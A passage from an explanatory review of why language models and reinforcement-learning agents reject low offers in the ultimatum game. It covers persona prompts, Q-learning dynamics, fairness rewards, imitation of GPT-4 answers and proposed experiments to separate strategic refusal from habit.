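A change in rejection under a persona prompt does not show whether the model has a firm preference of its own. Ferraz and colleagues' prompt tells the model that it is "representing a person" with a given personality. An accurate answer is a prediction of what that person would do, and a model could make that prediction even if its own preference were firm.

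Human thresholds also change with context. They rose in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment when proposers could see a responder's record, and in the Hamburg experiment people refused the same split less often when the proposer had no alternative. These changes are consistent with people having preferences, because a reputation changes what refusing achieves and a lack of alternatives changes what the offer reveals about the proposer. The old model that Aher and colleagues tested seemed to have thresholds that depended on the proposer's surname, which would be more worrying in people.

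Ferraz and colleagues' results somewhat favour the second reading. The choice of model explained about ten times as much of the variation as the level of D alone, and five models accepted €8 whatever their character. This suggests that models differ in their usual responses and that a mild description often isn't enough to change those responses. The evidence is modest, because those five models may have accepted out of habit, and their thresholds may have shifted within the range below 20%, where the experiment couldn't detect a change.

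An experimenter could design a better test by extending Teo's method of rewording the game. They would first measure a model's threshold without a character, then add irrelevant personal details, such as a favourite colour or a home town. A model with a stable default should keep roughly the same threshold throughout.

The experimenter could then give the model a ruthless persona, let it answer, and ask in the same conversation what it would choose for itself. The test could be repeated with a fair persona. If the model returned to its original threshold both times, the personas would have hidden a default without replacing it. If its answer stayed close to that of the persona it had just played, the first reading would become more plausible. Using an unfamiliar version of the game would reduce the risk that the model was only returning to a memorised figure.

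## Reinforcement-learning responders

Unlike a language model, a reinforcement-learning agent trained without text has no accounts of human play to copy. Its designer chooses the reward and can inspect the numbers that determine each decision. Such agents can still learn to demand half of the sum, even when money is their only reward.

### Q-learning in the ultimatum game

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of scores, or Q-values. Each row is a state, or situation the agent can be in, and each column is an action. Each score estimates the total reward, now and later, from taking that action in that state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score for its current state and occasionally tries a random one.

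In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learning players divide a sum of 1. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose one of the same three numbers as its acceptance threshold. The state was the previous round's offer and threshold, giving nine possible states. The players swapped roles every round, and each kept separate Q-tables for proposing and responding. Their only reward was their share of the money.

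The responder chose its threshold without seeing the current offer, much as people do under the strategy method. A threshold of 0.5 therefore earns the responder less than a threshold of 0.3 only if the proposer offers 0.3, and both earn the same if the proposer offers 0.5.

After each round, both players update the score of the action they took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × [π + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

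Here s is the state, a the action, and π the payoff the player just received. The last term, max Q(s′, a′), is the best score available in the next state. The learning rate η sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ, from 0 to just below 1, sets how much the next round's reward counts relative to the present one.

Suppose η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and a responder's threshold of 0.3 has a score of 2. The responder receives 0.3, and the best score in the next state is 3. The new score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.1. If a player received the same payoff x in every round, the score would settle at x / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, it would settle at 3 for a payoff of 0.3 and at 5 for 0.5.

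### When the players settle on an equal split

Zheng and colleagues ran the game for 100 million rounds before measuring what the players did. The outcome depended on both learning settings:

| Learning rate (η) | Discount factor (γ) | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and thresholds of 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and thresholds of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | No stable pattern |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Thresholds of 0.3, with nearly random offers |

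Equal splits became common only when players learned slowly and gave later rewards a lot of weight. Slow learners that gave later rewards little weight settled on the low offer. The results were similar whether roles were random or fixed, and in a chain of 50 players that each played with their two neighbours.

Learning went through two phases. The first lasted about 60,000 rounds and removed combinations of offers and thresholds that often ended in rejection. Responders stopped using the threshold of 0.8 because it led to rejection most often. Proposers then stopped offering 0.8, since lower offers had become safe and left them with more. An offer of 0.3 was always rejected at a threshold of 0.5, so that combination disappeared too.

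Three combinations remained: 0.5 offered to a responder that demanded 0.5, 0.3 offered to one that accepted 0.3, and 0.5 offered to one that would have accepted 0.3. In the second phase, proposers found that they could offer 0.3 to the responders that would accept it. Some of these responders then tried demanding 0.5. If the proposer raised its offer, both players settled on the equal split. If it did not, the responder earned nothing and went back to accepting 0.3.

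This branching happened early, and later experiments with a different threshold rarely changed the outcome. A formula that Zheng and colleagues derive for the proposer helps explain why. At γ = 0.9, a single refusal makes a settled proposer raise its offer only if its learning rate is above 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the same assumptions about its scores, the proposer would need about 16 refusals.

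### Why these refusals are strategic

The benefit of refusing is easiest to calculate when the roles are fixed and the proposer eventually offers more. If players alternate roles and always offer each other 0.3, each earns 0.3 as responder and 0.7 as proposer. They average 0.5, the same as with equal splits, so the average hides what a responder gains by refusing.

With fixed roles, a responder that always accepts 0.3 earns a discounted total of 0.3 / (1 − γ). If it refuses once and then receives 0.5 in every later round, it earns γ × 0.5 / (1 − γ). Refusing pays if

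γ × 0.5 > 0.3, or γ > 0.6

If the proposer gives way only after k refusals, the condition becomes γ^k > 0.6. The table shows the totals at γ = 0.9:

| Refusals before the offer rises to 0.5 | Responder's discounted total |
|---|---|
| None, and the responder always accepts 0.3 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 2.95 |

A responder can refuse up to four times and still gain from holding out for a better offer, but a fifth refusal turns the gain into a loss. Once the proposer's scores have settled, changing its offer would take about 16 refusals, so the responder has to make the attempt before then.

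The same calculation explains why the size of the low offer mattered. With a low offer of 0.1, nearly all players settled on the equal split. At 0.25 about 80% did, and at 0.45 the two outcomes were about equally common. A responder gains little by refusing 0.45. Refusing it once breaks even at γ = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, the discount factor Zheng and colleagues used for this comparison.

If there are no later rounds, a responder gains nothing by rejecting an offer. A responder with a threshold of 0.3 accepts every offer that one with a threshold of 0.5 accepts, and also accepts an offer of 0.3, so it never earns less in the current round.

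Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe the mechanism in similar terms. In this strategic rejection, responders accept an immediate loss because they earn more in the long run by forcing proposers to raise their offers. The 2024 paper concludes that maximising accumulated reward is enough to explain the emergence of fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. This explains how fair offers can arise between players who keep meeting, but not why people refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again.

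The paper also compares its agents with people, reporting that the agents would refuse offers below 20% about 80% of the time. This figure comes from the agents' thresholds. By the end of the first phase, nearly every deal succeeded, so the agents rarely refused an offer.

Responders demanded less when the proposer could not see their demands, which is further evidence that the demands were strategic. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which the proposer's state included only its own last offer, not the responder's threshold. When money was the only reward, both players settled on 0.3. The proposer still earned nothing when the responder refused, but it could no longer adjust its offer to the responder's last demand. Human responders in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment likewise demanded less when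 proposers could not see their record.

### How refusal can outlast its purpose

An agent that learned to refuse low offers for strategic reasons may keep refusing them after those reasons no longer apply. Suppose proposers have learned to make fair offers, and an offer of 10% arrives in only 1% of rounds. Refusing it costs 10% of the sum each time, but an average of only 0.1% per round, or one cent if the sum is $10. Ordinary variation in payoffs can easily hide such a small loss, so learning barely reduces the refusals.

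Refusals can persist even among learners that never look ahead. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) used a rule with no discount factor. Each strategy has a propensity, and a player chooses it with probability equal to its share of the total. If a strategy earns x, its propensity rises by x. A refused offer earns nothing, so it leaves the propensities unchanged.

In their simplified game, the players divide 10 units, and each has nine strategies. If a player starts with a total propensity of 10, spread equally, each strategy has a probability of 11%. A proposer that keeps 5 units after a successful deal becomes 41% likely to make the same demand again, while a responder that accepts 1 unit becomes only 19% likely to use the same strategy again. Proposers therefore learn to avoid refusals faster than responders learn to accept small offers. Once proposers stop making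 small offers, responders have few chances to learn that accepting them earns more than refusing.

Roth and Erev compared their simulations with people in four countries, who each played ten one-shot games against different opponents. In the first game, the most common proposal in all four countries was an equal split. By the tenth, it still was in the United States and Slovenia, but proposers most often kept 60% in Israel and 55% or 60% in Japan. Simulations that started from each country's initial behaviour diverged in much the same way. In simulations with random starting points, play stayed far from the textbook solution for a very long time. The version in which players experimented and gradually forgot old results began to approach that solution only in the very long term.

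Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reached a similar result with large populations. Players divided 40 units, and strategies that earned more than average became more common. Some players also made learning errors and picked up a strategy suited to a different game. These errors kept bringing low offers back, so there was always some pressure on responders to accept them. The outcome depended on which side made more errors:

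| Proposers who make learning errors | Responders who make learning errors | Most common final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 7 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 |

When low offers are rare, the pressure against refusing them is negligible compared with responders' errors, so enough responders remain willing to refuse them that making low offers is unprofitable. Gale and colleagues argue that responders will probably make more errors than proposers, because a responder who faces a small offer has little to lose from a wrong decision. When the researchers made errors depend on what was at stake, the final offer was 9 units, or a little over 20%, across a wide range of settings.

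They warn against giving that number much weight, since other assumptions about errors lead to different offers. They also expect play to reach the textbook solution eventually, but too slowly to matter for experiments. More generally, almost no responder in the final population refuses an offer, but many would refuse a very low one if they received it. An experimenter who offered such a responder 5% of the sum could easily mistake this habit for a taste for fairness. Gale and colleagues similarly attribute people's first refusals in the laboratory to norms from everyday bargaining, which is a version of the habit objection.

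### Rewarding equal payoffs

A designer can also make fairness part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues gave each player two Q-tables, one for money and one for fairness. Whenever both players received the same payoff, each earned a fairness reward r. This included rounds in which the responder refused and both got nothing. Players chose actions by combining the two scores:

combined score = (1 − ω) × money score + ω × fairness score

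where ω is the weight on fairness. The roles were fixed, and the offers, thresholds and learning settings were the same as before, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

As the weight on fairness increased, proposers offered an equal split more often, but responders' thresholds rose, fell, and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues call the responders in the middle range "forgiving" and attribute the reversal to competition between the two goals.

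A calculation for a single round suggests a more specific explanation. For a responder offered 0.3, accepting is worth 0.3 × (1 − ω), and refusing is worth ω × r because it makes the payoffs equal. With r = 0.2, the values are:

| Weight on fairness (ω) | Value of accepting 0.3 | Value of refusing 0.3 | Threshold most responders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
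| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

At ω = 0.2, refusing loses value in the current round, so the high threshold probably still serves to obtain better offers later. At ω = 0.5, proposers offer half because of their own fairness reward, and responders have little reason to hold out. At ω = 0.8, refusing 0.3 is worth more than accepting it even if no other round follows. For r = 0.2, this is true when ω exceeds 0.6. Two responders could therefore have the same threshold of 0.5 for different reasons.

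The low thresholds at ω = 0.5 are weak evidence of forgiveness. Proposers offered 0.3 only when exploring at random, so both thresholds nearly always produced the same equal split.

Zhang and colleagues also tested proposers that were rewarded only for money and whose only input was their own last offer. They offered 0.3 of the total when responders put little weight on fairness, and raised their offers to 0.5 as the responders' fairness reward and its weight increased. The responders' preference for fairness was therefore enough to produce equal splits.

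A responder with a strong enough fairness reward will refuse an unequal split, giving up money with no later gain. It therefore has a non-strategic fairness preference, though only because the designer put it there. Refusing still brings it more total reward than accepting. Unlike human inequality aversion, the preference does not depend on the size of the gap. With ω = 0.8 and r = 0.2, accepting 70% of the sum is worth 0.14 and refusing it is worth 0.16, so in a single game this responder would refuse the offer because it is not exactly half.

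### Learning to refuse by imitation

An agent can also learn to reject offers from examples. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, took their examples from GPT-4, which they told to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness. They asked it ten times whether Jerry would accept each whole-dollar offer out of $10, and trained a small neural network to reproduce the answers. The proposer was a simple learning program that tried different offers and favoured those that earned it the most.

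A responder trained on money alone accepted any split, and the proposer learned to make very unequal offers. The agents settled on $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder when the responder was the "human" one, and on roughly equal shares when it was the "fair" one.

The $8 and $2 split does not fit the examples well. GPT-4's "human" Jerry accepted $2 in 20% of answers, $3 in 90%, and $4 or more every time. If the trained responder had matched these rates, the proposer would have earned an average of $1.60 by offering $2 and $6.30 by offering $3. The trained responder may have accepted $2 more often than GPT-4 did.

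The "fair" Jerry behaved even more strangely, accepting $5 in only 40% of answers, refusing every other offer from $0 to $9, and always accepting $10. The proposer learned to offer about half because no other offer earned it any money. This shows that a fair outcome can come from a responder with a very odd rule for what counts as fair.

Coletta and colleagues wanted to simulate people and treat memorised human behaviour as an advantage, but it is a drawback for studying motives. The training rewards the network for matching GPT-4's answers, regardless of what those answers would earn in the game. When the network refuses $1, losing the $1 does not itself reduce its training reward, so its refusals are evidence only of what the training examples contained.

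### Freezing an agent and testing it on single games

An experimenter could find out what keeps an agent refusing by changing its training in stages. The experimenter would first train a responder in repeated games until its behaviour settled, then switch off learning and random exploration and give it single offers from proposers that do not react to its answers. Finally, the experimenter would turn learning back on in games where refusing can't improve any later offer, and record how quickly the refusals declined. Zheng and colleagues measured agents that were still learning and still facing the same partner, so their results do not show what would happen in these later stages.

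The frozen agent's state consists of the previous round's offer and threshold, which a single game doesn't have. The experimenter could start the test from each of the nine states the agent encountered in training. Adding an empty tenth state would be a poor choice, since the agent's scores there would still be random. An agent that sees the offer before answering would also be better, because the test would then measure its reaction to a low offer rather than a threshold chosen in advance.

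If the frozen agent refuses, the experimenter can use its scores to help explain why. A responder trained only on money may have a high score for refusing because refusals used to lead to better offers, and nothing in its state indicates that the game now ends after one round. To find out whether it could learn the difference, the experimenter could mix single and repeated games in training and label each one. An agent that refused only in games labeled as repeated would have learned to refuse strategically.

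The last stage tests whether the refusals depend on later rewards. Suppose a responder trained at γ = 0.9 has learned a score of 4.5 for refusing 0.1, the value of one refusal followed by 0.5 forever. Its score for accepting is 1, the value of receiving 0.1 forever. The experimenter now sets γ to 0 and keeps η at 0.1. Each refusal earns nothing and lowers the score for refusing by 10%. After 15 refusals that score is 0.93, which is below the score for accepting, so the responder accepts for the first time.

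This takes 15 rounds if every offer is 0.1, but about 1,500 if such an offer arrives once in 100 rounds. The experimenter should therefore present low offers often and count how many the agent has faced, rather than counting rounds. Otherwise, a habit that the agent has had too few low offers to unlearn could look like a lasting preference.

If each agent kept its original reward, a responder trained only on money should gradually stop refusing. One with a fairness weight of 0.8 and a reward of 0.2 should keep refusing, because refusing 0.3 still brings it more reward than accepting. An imitation-trained responder would keep refusing as long as it learned from the same examples, and should stop if the experimenter started rewarding it for money instead.

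A decline in refusals would show that they had depended on a reward that was no longer present. It would not prove that the frozen agent lacked a preference, because further training can remove a preference as well as a habit.

The same design could work for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The experimenter would need to measure the model's threshold in single games before this training, because it may have already learned from text to refuse low offers. The model would then play repeated games with its total points as the reward, and face single offers again after training stopped. If its threshold had risen only in prompts that described repeated games, the model would have learned when refusing earns it more points. If the threshold had also risen in prompts that clearly ruled out any later round, the model would have carried a bargaining habit into games where refusing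 only loses it points.
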